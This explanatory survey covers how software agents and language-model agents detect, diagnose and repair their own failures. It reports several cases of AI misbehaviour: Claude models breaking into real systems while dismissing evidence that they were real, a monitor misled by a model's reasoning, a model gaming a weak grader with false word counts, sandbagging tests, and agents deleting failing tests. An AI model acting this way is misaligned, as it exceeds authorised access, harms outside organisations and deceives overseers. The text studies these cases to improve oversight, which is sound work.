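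Researchers have since compiled similar lists for language-model agents. MAST, a classification for systems of several agents working together, sorts failures from over 1,600 runs into 14 types, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). HORIZON applies seven categories to more than 3,100 runs, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026). These lists describe many failures with a few labels, but a label may not identify a failure's cause. In MAST's data, for example, failures to verify work are also frequent in runs that succeed.

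### Explaining a failure from a record of reasoning

Meta-AQUA, the story-reading program, diagnoses its failures in much more detail. It searches a library of stored patterns, called meta-explanations, for one that partly matches the trace of its reasoning. It uses that pattern to identify which parts of the reasoning may be at fault and to set a learning goal. A planner then chooses learning procedures that change the program's memory to meet that goal.

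Cox and colleagues illustrate this with a person who calls a new acquaintance Bill when the acquaintance's name is John. The person had confused John with someone he already knew, because the cues in the conversation didn't match the ones under which he had stored John's name. The meta-explanation for this kind of mistake identifies the storage cues as the likely fault, and the learning goal is to store the name under better ones. The metacognitive loop has no model of memory, so it could probably only classify this as a model error.

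Cox and colleagues describe Meta-AQUA's method as knowledge-rich and the loop's as knowledge-light. Someone has to supply Meta-AQUA with a pattern for each way its reasoning can go wrong, and it can't explain a failure that resembles none of them. The loop can assign an unfamiliar failure to some category, but the category may give little guidance about what to change. Meta-AQUA also only reads stories, so it has no sensors or motors that can fail, whereas the loop has to handle failures in both.

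### Finding the decisive error in an agent's log

A language-model agent's transcript also records its reasoning. Unlike Meta-AQUA's trace, the transcript is ordinary text that doesn't mark which earlier statement each action depended on, so a person or another model has to work that out.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of such a diagnosis as finding the earliest decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned failure into success. For example, if one agent looks up a wrong figure and another fails to catch it, correcting either mistake might save the task, but the first agent's mistake counts because it came earlier. This convention is sensible, though a developer might find it easier to improve the checking.

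Zhang and colleagues collected logs of failures from 127 multi-agent systems and asked three experts to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. The experts spent 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before they discussed them. The researchers then gave the logs to language models, which read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the step only 14.2 per cent.

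Newer models are much better at this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on logs from the same collection. The figures below show how often each model identified the decisive step.

| Model | Short logs (9 steps on average) | Long logs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
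| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of 28 logs, in which case Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by only one. All five models missed the decisive step in most of the long logs. They were better at identifying the agent responsible, which Opus 5 did in 82.1 per cent of them. Knowing the agent may be enough to decide which component needs attention.

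Training on this task also helps. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on logs with deliberately introduced errors. It outperformed much larger models of its time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues found that small open models encode more information about the decisive step than appears in their answers. With the best of three prompting methods, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified the step in 14.3 per cent of the short logs. A probe that read the model's activations identified it in 47.6 per cent. Because the probe was trained on labelled logs, some of its advantage may come from learning where in a log the labelled step usually falls. The researchers raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2 per cent by strengthening the connection between the parts that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer.

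Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* how misleading such patterns can be. They studied simulated customer-service agents that failed without producing an error message. A rule that always attributed the failure to the last step, without using the log, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. It was right so often because most of these agents had given up, and the labels for such runs mark the step where the agent gave up, usually near the end.

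The researchers also replayed the runs to find the point after which success was no longer possible. Only 66 of the 596 failures had such a point, and on those the rule did little better than chance. In the other 530, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped. Asking which step caused such a failure makes little sense, because the agent failed by omitting steps. A general category such as "the procedure is incomplete" would be a better diagnosis.

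Experts also disagree more about which step caused a failure than about which agent did. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found agreement between annotators of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore be defensible alternative diagnoses.

AgentRx comes closest to the metacognitive loop's use of explicit expectations. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, it has a language model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy, then checks every step against them. A second stage diagnoses the failure from the resulting list of violations, which requires less reasoning than starting from the raw log. The model writes the constraints after the run, though, so they can help explain a failure but not interrupt it.

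### Testing a diagnosis by running it again

Whether a mistake was decisive depends on what would have happened without it, but a log records only what did happen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone reading the log therefore can't tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. In one collection of tests, attackers planted harmful instructions where an agent would find them. The instructions arrived through an online service's response in 84.6 per cent of all tasks and 84.9 per cent of successful attacks, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to this route.

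Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose testing a diagnosis by returning the agent to an earlier point in the run, changing only the part of its history that supposedly caused the failure, and letting it continue. If the failure still happens as often, the diagnosis was probably wrong. They cite a related experiment, ChainSWE, that changed the environment instead. Agents fixed a series of bugs, working either in the code left by their earlier fixes or in a corrected copy. They solved 58.9 per cent of the bugs in the corrected code but 36.5 per cent in their own, so many of their failures came from damage they had already done.

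*REFLECT* identifies a suspect step, reruns the task with a correction for that error, and uses the result to revise its diagnosis. The metacognitive loop similarly treats a failed repair as evidence against its first diagnosis. *Who&When Pro* avoids the labelling problem by replaying the start of a successful run and then introducing an error. This has produced 12,326 failures with known causes, although introduced errors may differ from those agents make on their own.

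A replay can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare and in 20 when failures were more common. The saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed the differences. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the fault.

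An agent at work can rarely undo an action to find out whether that action caused the problem. For example, it can't unsend an email. But it can run small tests that distinguish between possible causes, such as visiting the second rewarded square or checking which file a program loads.

### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes a case of misdiagnosis. Several Claude models were working on security exercises whose instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake gave them access to the real internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. The models encountered plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real, but two of them largely explained it away.

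Anthropic took the outputs that Claude Mythos 5 had received during its incident and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the output as real in about 1 per cent of cases. It had not addressed the question in 27 per cent, and in 72 per cent it had described the output as part of the simulation. When it found many genuine websites, for example, it concluded that the simulation was very elaborate.

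An unreleased research model did better. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It judged that 31 per cent of the evidence from this period pointed to a real system, while a separate copy of the model put the figure at 66 per cent. Some of the evidence was confusing, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. But the mistake was not a fluke, as the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75 per cent of Anthropic's replays of the deliberation.

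The comparison with separate copies exaggerates the bias somewhat. The models had been told they were in a simulation and could reasonably give that some weight, while the copies judged each output without that context. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, but for the original run it counted only what Mythos 5 wrote unprompted.

The models' instructions can't justify the whole gap, though. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent starts with a probability of 0.949 that it is in an ordinary simulation, 0.05 that its surroundings are real, and 0.001 that it is in a perfect replica of the internet. If the evidence then rules out an ordinary simulation, the remaining probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001, so the agent should be 98 per cent sure that its surroundings are real. A perfect replica would explain every observation, but so would the real internet,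 which was far more likely to begin with. Mythos 5 kept its diagnosis by moving from "a simulation" to "a very elaborate simulation" whenever the evidence required it, without accounting for how improbable the diagnosis had become.

A better diagnosis might not have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added evidence that the target was real. With this evidence, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. Telling the model explicitly that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22 per cent of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

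In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September, it revised this diagnosis, attributing the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their own statements. Readings of Mythos 5's activations gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive and found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. On a new test for biased reasoning, the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates.

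The same reasoning can mislead a separate monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. The separate copies of Mythos 5, which saw the evidence without the argument, mostly judged this correctly.

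## Choosing a response and checking that it works

A diagnosis is rarely certain, so an agent often has to act on a probable cause and use the result to check whether the diagnosis was right. The metacognitive loop gives the agent a short list of general responses, each of which suits some anomalies and makes others worse.

| Response | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the anomaly | It is small or likely to pass | A real fault gets worse |
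| Try again | The cause comes and goes, such as a lost message | The agent repeats something that can't work, or pays the same bill twice |
| Check the data or equipment | A false reading would explain the anomaly | The check takes time, and a faulty sensor may pass it |
| Make a small random change | The agent is stuck and mistakes are cheap | A random action near a cliff or in a live database does lasting damage |
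| Relearn | The world has changed for good | The agent loses knowledge that was still useful |
| Ask for help | A person has information or authority that the agent lacks | Nobody answers, or the agent asks so often that people stop reading its questions |
| Stop | Going on is harmful or pointless | The task stays undone, and some machines, such as aircraft, can't safely stop |

Relearning can be drastic or mild, as in the grid-world learner's choice between discarding its policy and exploring more. *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (Perlis and Cox, 2012) describes a mild adjustment in simulated search-and-rescue robots. When collisions become more frequent, a robot changes its safe distance from obstacles, its speed and the time it spends planning a path, and it can easily reverse all of these changes. At the other extreme, Perlis and Cox had started to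 explore agents that decide which new skill they need, begin a training programme and monitor their own progress.

### Conversations that go wrong

The group tried out these responses most fully in its dialogue systems. In the "Boston train" case, a user says "no" to the program's choice of train and then repeats the same order. Perlis, Purang and colleagues were still designing a solution in 1999, when they pointed out in *Modeling Time and Meta-Reasoning in Dialogue via Active Logic* that "no" could mean the user had changed their mind, was being incoherent, or objected to what the program had just done. Only the last reading makes sense of an identical order. To reach it, the program has to remember what it did between the two commands.

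The finished program tries a different train in Boston, and if there is none, it asks the user to name the train. *Metacognitive Guidance in a Dialog Agent*, by McNany, Josyula and colleagues, describes the same behaviour in ALFRED, the later dialogue system. When told to send "the Chicago train" to New York, ALFRED chooses Metroliner. If the user says no and repeats the request, ALFRED finds Metroliner in its record of failed choices and sends Northstar instead. The original program also tried again, but it kept no record of failed choices, so it chose the same train.

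When a user says "Send the Metro to Boston", ALFRED doesn't recognise the word "Metro" and has no alternative to try. It asks what the word means, learns that it is another name for Metroliner, and carries out the order. Asking takes little time or effort because the user is present and can answer in a few words.

Sometimes a program should ask even though it could guess. Perlis and colleagues give the example of a spoken order, "Send the new Stanton train to Maryland", which could mean a train in a town called New Stanton or one that has just arrived in Stanton. The two would be capitalized differently in writing, but they sound the same. A guess is reasonable if the user can correct it before it does any harm, as with the Boston train. If the wrong train would be halfway to Maryland before anyone noticed, it is better to ask.

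Asking the user for help doesn't work if the user never answers. ALFRED expects every pause in a conversation to last less than 100 of its time steps. A longer pause creates a contradiction in its knowledge base, and it says "Please tell me what to do now." An early version repeated this at the same interval until the user replied or closed the program. Haidarian and colleagues describe a better sequence, where the system repeats its question, then asks whether everything is OK, and finally may stop expecting an answer.

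McNany and colleagues propose that ALFRED also adapt to slow users. If a user replies 105 steps after a violation, ALFRED would raise its limit from 100 steps to 105. They were still running a pilot study of pauses when they wrote the paper, and they report no results.

Revising an expectation is tempting because it removes any anomaly, and it is the right response when a user types slowly. But if the vehicle at the fence had learned to expect no forward movement, it would have stayed there without detecting a problem. McNany and colleagues distinguish errors in the agent's own assumptions, which it can correct by changing its expectations, from events it can't control, such as the user leaving. However, the agent can't tell a slow user from one who has left until the slow user replies.

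### Trial and error with a tank

Once the group's Bolo program had inferred that only forts with intact armour destroyed its tank, it searched for an action that would reduce the armour. Haidarian and colleagues had not told it of any action that would, so it ranked its actions by how likely each was to do so and tested them in turn. Firing at a fort reduced its armour, and the program added this step to its plan.

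The diagnosis made these trials far more useful than random movements because the program could judge each one by whether it reduced the armour. The program also learned from the failures which effects its other actions did not have. Haidarian and colleagues don't report how many actions it tried, so it is hard to judge how much the ranking helped.

The program could risk experimenting because Bolo replaces the player's tank whenever it is destroyed, whereas a real vehicle would have had only one attempt.

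The tank's recovery also took two responses in a particular order. Schmill and colleagues (2007) explain that the program had to build a model of the armoured fort and then make a new plan. If it had planned first, it would have used the old model and probably driven into the fort again. A list that ranks single responses can't show that one response has to come before another.

### Which response to try first

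When several responses might work, the agent has to weigh how much each one costs against how likely it is to succeed. In the 2008 version of the loop, the designer of the host declares the costs and the Bayesian network supplies the probabilities. Schmill and colleagues combine them into an expected cost:

expected cost = cost × (1 − probability that the response works)

The loop first tries the response with the lowest expected cost, which is the response's cost multiplied by its probability of failure. For example, a robot with a faulty sensor reading might have to choose between a full reset and recalibrating the sensor. The reset has a cost of 10 and works with a probability of 0.95, so its expected cost is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Recalibration has a cost of 1 and works with a probability of 0.3, so its expected cost is 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. The loop therefore tries the reset first.

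Resetting first is the wrong choice. If the robot recalibrates first, it uses 1 unit and has a 0.7 chance of also needing the reset, for an average of 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 units. If it resets first, it uses 10 units and has a 0.05 chance of also needing the recalibration, for an average of 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 10.05 units.

The formula is wrong because it counts the cost of a response only when the response fails, although the agent incurs that cost either way. Under this formula, any response that is certain to work has an expected cost of zero, even rebuilding the whole robot.

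A better rule follows from comparing the two orders in general. Let response A cost *a* and work with probability *p*, and let response B cost *b* and work with probability *q*. Trying A first costs a + (1 − p)b on average, and trying B first costs b + (1 − q)a. The first amount is smaller whenever

a/p < b/q

So the agent should divide the cost of each response by its probability of success and start with the lowest result. Recalibration comes to 1/0.3 = 3.3 and the reset to 10/0.95 = 10.5, so the agent should try recalibration first. The costs should include any delay. If leaving the robot idle while it tests the recalibration adds 10 to the cost, recalibration comes to 11/0.3, or about 37, and the agent should try the reset first.

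The comparison assumes that one response's failure doesn't change the other's chance of working. Often it does. For example, a failed recalibration is evidence that the sensor was not the problem. The agent can allow for this by recalculating the scores after each failure, when the loop already updates its probabilities.

Other papers by the group describe the choice differently. In 2007, Schmill and colleagues wrote that the loop tries responses in order of expected utility, and Cox and Perlis used the same term in 2011. Neither paper gives a formula. The obvious one multiplies the value of fixing the fault by the probability of success and subtracts the cost. If a working sensor is worth 20, the expected utility is 0.95 × 20 − 10 = 9 for the reset and 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 for recalibration, so the agent would still reset first.

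The calculation so far omits what the agent can do after its first response. Recalibrating first and resetting only if necessary fixes the fault with a probability of 0.965 and reduces utility by 8 on average, so its expected utility is 0.965 × 20 − 8 = 11.3. Resetting first and recalibrating only if necessary has an expected utility of 9.25. Expected utility gives the right answer only if the agent calculates it for whole sequences of responses.

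An agent can also use the value of a repair to decide when to stop trying. Stopping doesn't fix anything, so a rule based on the chance of success can't rank it. A response is worth trying only if its cost divided by its probability of success is less than the value of the repair. This ratio is 3.3 for recalibration and 10.5 for the reset, so if a working sensor is worth only 8, only recalibration is worth trying. The robot should recalibrate once and, if that doesn't work, stop trying to repair the sensor.

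Under any of these rules, how often the agent asks for help depends largely on the penalty the designer assigns to taking up a person's attention. If a question has a penalty of 1 and works nine times in ten, it scores 1.1 and beats almost every other response, so the agent would ask about every anomaly.

### Checking the repair

After a response, the loop continues monitoring. If no expectation fails again, it makes the change permanent and closes the case. If the problem returns, it lowers its estimate of how likely the response is to work, adds any new evidence, recalculates and recommends the next response.

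The hard part is deciding when a response has failed, because some repairs take time, some need feedback from the host, and some work only part of the time. Schmill and colleagues left this question open in 2008. The grid-world learner always waited 2,000 moves before deciding.

If a fault was intermittent, a period without errors is weak evidence that the repair worked. A gripper that drops one object in ten still has a 35 per cent chance of handling the next ten without a mistake after a repair that did nothing. The chance of an error-free run falls below 5 per cent only when the run reaches 29 objects.

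An alarm can also stop because the response removed the alarm and left the problem. In the Boston train case, the program expected its beliefs to be consistent. Dropping the older command made them consistent again, but the wrong train was still on its way. Schmill and colleagues call this a recovery, because the program could continue, and distinguish it from a repair, which would stop the mistake from happening again. A programming agent could also remove an alarm without fixing the problem by deleting a failing test. To tell whether a response worked, the agent has to check the original goal as well as the expectation that failed.

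A repair can also cause a new anomaly, and repairing that one can cause another. This could continue forever in two ways. The first is an endless stack of monitors, each watching the one below. Perlis and colleagues avoid this by having a single stream of reasoning that looks back over its own recent steps, so the agent needs no second monitor to check the first. The second is that reasoning about itself might lead the agent into vicious circles, a risk they acknowledge and were still investigating.

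The agent could also make an endless series of attempts, which a single stream of reasoning doesn't prevent. Anderson and Perlis rely on their rule that too long a delay is itself an anomaly, which eventually forces the agent to ask for help or give up. This is sound because the agent can measure the delay even if everything else it believes about the problem is wrong.

The designer still has to decide how much delay to allow. A software agent can make hundreds of changes in a few minutes, so it may also need a limit on the number of attempts. Because a request for help may go unanswered, the last response on the list has to be one the agent can carry out alone.

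### Asking a language model to look again

The simplest repair a language model can attempt is to reread its answer and revise it. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. In several earlier studies that reported success, the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should revise.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found that whether self-correction helps depends heavily on the task. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer without any tools or hints, and produced a final version. One task was a logic puzzle in which the model had to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list held. Finding a solution is hard, but the model can check one by going through the conditions.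 Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where the model has no such way to check its answer.

The percentages below are calculated from the reported counts of changed answers. "Corrected" is the share of wrong answers that became right, and "spoiled" is the share of right answers that became wrong.

| Model | Puzzle: corrected | Puzzle: spoiled | Exam: corrected | Exam: spoiled |
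|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

The models could evidently tell good answers from bad ones on the puzzles, but four of the five abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the exam. Gemini Pro did better on the exam, though Stav and colleagues used version 2.5 for it and version 3 for the puzzles.

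Exam scores still rose slightly for every model, but that doesn't necessarily mean self-correction worked. Haiku went from 11 to 13.5 per cent because it started with so many wrong answers that correcting a few of them outweighed losing most of its right ones. If each question had five options, random guessing would score 20 per cent, so changing answers blindly could also have raised Haiku's score.

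Reviewing can also do harm. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. An agent that revises nearly everything isn't detecting errors. Stav and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high revision rate as a sign that the review instructions need changing.

They also had two language models rate how easy the answers were to verify for each task in a third benchmark, a collection of reasoning problems. Reviewing helped more on tasks rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). The 2023 finding therefore still holds for questions where the model has nothing to check its answer against, but it was too pessimistic about problems with explicit conditions.

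The experiment did not include models that tried again without seeing their first answer, so some of the improvement on the puzzles may come from having a second attempt. Gemini Pro solved 97 per cent of the puzzles on its first attempt, which left little to correct. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason.

### Correction with outside evidence

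An agent can use a test result or an error message to see which answers to leave alone. If a perfect checker had let each model revise only its wrong exam answers, and the models had corrected the same ones as before, Haiku would have scored 22 per cent instead of 13.5, DeepSeek 28.5 instead of 20, and Gemini Pro about 45 instead of 35. The models would have been no better at finding answers. Early studies that used the correct answers to guide revision were therefore misleading, because they measured the value of the checker together with the ability of the model.

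An agent that writes code often has such a checker, one that can run the program. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment could only read the code, and they were little better than chance at separating good repairs from bad ones. But outside evidence is also limited, because a failing test shows that something is wrong without showing what. The agent that edits the wrong copy of a file therefore gets accurate feedback after every edit and still doesn't recover.

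Training with a weak checker can teach a model to hide its errors. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grading program was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its true length. The program often accepted these labels.

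### Training a model to admit failure

OpenAI used this task in its work on confessions, a method for getting models to report their own failures. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, OpenAI instructed it to write a separate report. The report covered what the answer should have achieved, whether it had achieved each point, and any doubts or difficult decisions. In training, another model graded the report only for honesty, and this grade did not affect the reward for the answer. The model could therefore cheat on the task, keep the reward for cheating, and earn a further reward for admitting it.

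In the letter-writing experiment, the same weak grader judged both the model's answers and its confessions. The grader became worse at detecting bad answers as the model learned to deceive it, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training they reported nearly every failure.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to what is easiest for the model. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward. Afterwards, it might have the same 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a false confession. But a true confession can point to the exact line that cheats, which is easy to write and verify, so it will usually succeed more than half the time.

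Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of all cases. The total includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the figure doesn't show what share of violations went unconfessed. That share would be one in ten if the model broke its instructions in 44 per cent of cases, and one in five if it did so in 22 per cent.

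Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was much more likely to state that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test in which the model was told it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent, to see whether it would do badly on purpose. The trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't give the reason.

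Almost all the failures that the model didn't confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. This is the most important result for anomaly detection. Confession training makes a model more willing to report the problems it notices but no better at noticing them, so an agent that has misdiagnosed its situation will honestly report that all is well.

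Barak and colleagues point out that the format also allows a model to answer honestly about the points it is asked to cover while leaving out problems nobody asked about. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can find some of these problems, and in many of their tests it did better than a monitor that read the confession. However, those tests mostly measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which the model might not classify as a failure that it should confess.

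They also wonder whether a model can describe its own work more accurately than someone else's, because it still has access to the internal activity that produced the work. Khullar and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this, since models rated their own actions more leniently in the same conversation. But confession training, which those models didn't have, might remove that leniency.

### Asking and stopping before the answer

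A confession comes after the model has acted. In the letter example, the model should have responded earlier, when it wrote in its reasoning that exact word counts were hard to guarantee and that it "should approximate". It could have counted the words with a short script, asked whether approximate lengths would do, or told the user that the counts might be wrong. Instead, it wrote the letter and labelled the sentences with false counts.

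The confession's list of doubts and ambiguities contains the kind of information an agent needs to ask a good question. A developer could request the same list before the agent starts, and have the agent ask the user about the items that would change the result. OpenAI's experiments didn't test this, and a model would still need some way to judge which doubts are worth an interruption. ALFRED's need to ask was obvious, because a word was either in its dictionary or not. A language model can find a plausible meaning for almost any instruction, so it rarely has to ask.

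Impossible tasks present a similar difficulty. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes tests that included problems with no legitimate solution, on which a model might cheat. The trained model was much more likely than the ordinary one to confess to bad behaviour. An honest report that a task was impossible is useful, but it would be better if the agent stopped and said so. This training gives the model no direct reason to do that, because the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

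A developer might try to discourage bad behaviour by penalising what models confess to. The Center for AI Safety warns that confessions could then lose their value. Such training favours models that have learned to conceal bad behaviour as much as models that behave well and confess honestly.

### When to hand the problem to a person

An agent can reasonably repair itself when it can undo the change and check the result. The search-and-rescue robot that slows down after several collisions can do both, because it can speed up again and count any further collisions. Discarding everything it has learned about a building without asking first would be harder to justify, because it may not be able to recover that knowledge.

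Changes to the agent's own expectations need more caution, even when they are easy to reverse. An agent that raises its limit on pauses or relaxes an alarm threshold also removes the evidence that would show the change was a mistake. A designer can let the agent make small changes within fixed bounds and require a person to approve larger ones.

Some anomalies need a person to resolve them, however capable the agent is. Only the user knows which train they meant, and only the owner of a system can decide whether an agent may go beyond its instructions to finish a job, so more diagnosis by the agent won't help. In the case of the models that broke into real systems during security exercises, evidence that a target might be real did not reduce how often Mythos 5 carried out its plan. If the harness had enforced a rule requiring a person's approval at any sign of a real system, the decision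 to proceed would not have depended on the model's own conclusion.

Handing over a problem works best when the agent reports what it expected, what it observed and what it has already tried. ALFRED's question about "Metro" worked because it identified the one word the user had to explain. The request "Please tell me what to do now" left the user to work out what had gone wrong.

The agent also has to ask for help while it still can. Once the satellite had turned its dish away from Earth, it could not receive help or act on advice. An agent that is about to cut its own connection, delete its only copy of some data or use up its remaining budget should ask first, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

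## How far the older systems got and where they stopped

The Maryland group claimed that the general-purpose version of the metacognitive loop was both domain-general and anomaly-general. Schmill and colleagues call a monitor domain-general if a designer can connect it to a wide variety of hosts with little work, and anomaly-general if its categories cover virtually every anomaly. The two claims are separate because a monitor might, for example, be easy to connect to an aircraft but have no category for the aircraft's faults.

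By 2012, the group had tried some version of the loop on a long list of hosts:

| Host | Monitor | What the group reported | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world learner | Written for this host | Average reward with and without a monitor | Controlled comparison |
| Train dialogue program | Written for this host | Better replies in particular conversations | Demonstration |
| Commonsense reasoner | Rules in active logic | Worked examples, such as sorting out an ambiguous name | Demonstration |
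| Bolo tank | Written for this host | The program learned to shoot at armoured forts | Demonstration |
| Search-and-rescue robots | On-board monitor compatible with the general module | Changes of speed and distance after collisions | Demonstration |
| Simulated Mars rover | General module | The module ran with the rover's planner and controller | Working connection |
| Physical robots and a simulated air traffic control system | General module | The module connected to them | Working connection |

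Haidarian and colleagues describe the problem of the ambiguous name. A user talks about a man whom the program takes to be its unmarried friend John. The user then mentions the man's wife, and later calls him John. To make sense of this, the program has to detect that two different people are named John.

The best evidence that monitoring helps comes from the grid-world experiment, the only one that compared performance with and without the loop over many runs, but its monitor was custom-made. The general module, which both claims are about, connected to several hosts, but the group published no comparable figures for it. Perlis and Cox write that the loop improved performance in all five of the systems they list, and Cox and Perlis call it effective in "numerous domains", but neither statement comes with a measurement.

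### One monitor for almost any host

Haidarian and colleagues describe connecting the module to a host as basically "plug-and-play". They say the designer of an existing host needs to extract only the host's expectations and possible corrections, which generally doesn't require extensive modification.

The designer still has to know a lot. In Schmill and colleagues' version, the designer declares each action, its cost, and properties such as "employs reinforcement learning". Without that last declaration, the loop can't select the response "reset the Q-values", however good its diagnosis. A fair measure of domain generality would include the hours a designer spent on each new host and how much the host improved. The group reported neither for the general module.

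The grid-world study offers a little evidence of transfer. Besides Q-learning, the researchers tried SARSA and prioritized sweeping. SARSA updates its estimates using the move the agent makes next, instead of the best available one. Prioritized sweeping builds a model of the world and first updates the values that new information affects most. Monitoring generally helped, although the sophisticated monitor did worse than no monitor after some medium-sized changes. This shows that the approach isn't tied to one learning rule, but the researchers tested all the learners in the same small grid with the same kind of change.

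The working connections to rovers and robots show that the interface is flexible, but not that the module helps, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would connect to them just as easily.

### One list for almost any failure

Perlis and Cox planned to test the second claim by listing the indications, failures and responses for each kind of host, then extracting what the lists had in common. If the lists had a lot in common, one list might work for every kind of host.

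The researchers completed this work for dialogue systems, where they wanted a computer to recognise that a person was dissatisfied with the conversation and act on it. They read studies of how people talk to each other and to machines, and ran experiments in which people talked to chatbots. From this they produced a full set of linked categories that the module could use. However, a list for one kind of host isn't enough to determine how much it shares with others. Perlis and Cox describe the search-and-rescue robots' categories as "compatible" with the general module, which is a weaker claim than saying the same categories were enough.

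Paisner and colleagues derived the categories from data instead. In their simulated delivery service, they removed the operation for unloading planes in one period and the operation for unloading trucks in another. Their network assigned the two problems to entirely separate groups of nodes. As the program's window filled with abnormal plans, the readings also moved to nodes further from normal, so the network's output reflected the severity of each problem as well as its type.

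This is one of the programme's few measured results about assessment, though it covers only two faults in a simple world. A network that adds categories as needed can't run out of them, but each new category comes without a name, a cause or a response. The hand-written list supplies all three, but a failure may not fit any of its categories. Neither design has been shown to find a useful repair for an unfamiliar failure in an unfamiliar host.

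### What the researchers criticised in 2011

In 2011, Cox and colleagues reviewed the metacognitive loop and Meta-AQUA, the story-reading program, and found large gaps in both. Meta-AQUA had no model of action. The loop could control a robot in the real world, but it had a weak model of perception, no model of memory, and no way to interpret events at a higher level.

Neither system had an episodic memory, a record of specific past events and its own actions. Neither had an explicit model of itself, so it couldn't identify, for example, which kinds of task it was good at. They also had no measure of confidence while they worked, so they couldn't judge whether they were getting close to an answer. The loop's rule against long delays is a crude substitute. It can stop an agent that has spent too long on a problem, but it treats an agent one step from the solution the same as one that is making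 no progress.

A footnote in the same paper weakens the evidence more than any of these gaps. Cox and colleagues write that the navigation and reinforcement-learning versions of the loop "were not metacognitive in the strict sense". Those versions had no explicit store of knowledge, and they monitored and controlled behaviour directly instead of beliefs. By the researchers' own standard, therefore, the programme's one controlled comparison did not test metacognition in the strict sense.

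*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which a system is metacognitive if it uses a model of itself to control itself. Statistics about the system's own behaviour can serve as the model, but a model of its body can't. A learner that tracks its average reward arguably qualifies. The label doesn't matter to an engineer who wants a vehicle to stop pushing against a fence. But success in monitoring rewards is not evidence that a system can find the faults in its own reasoning, which is much harder.

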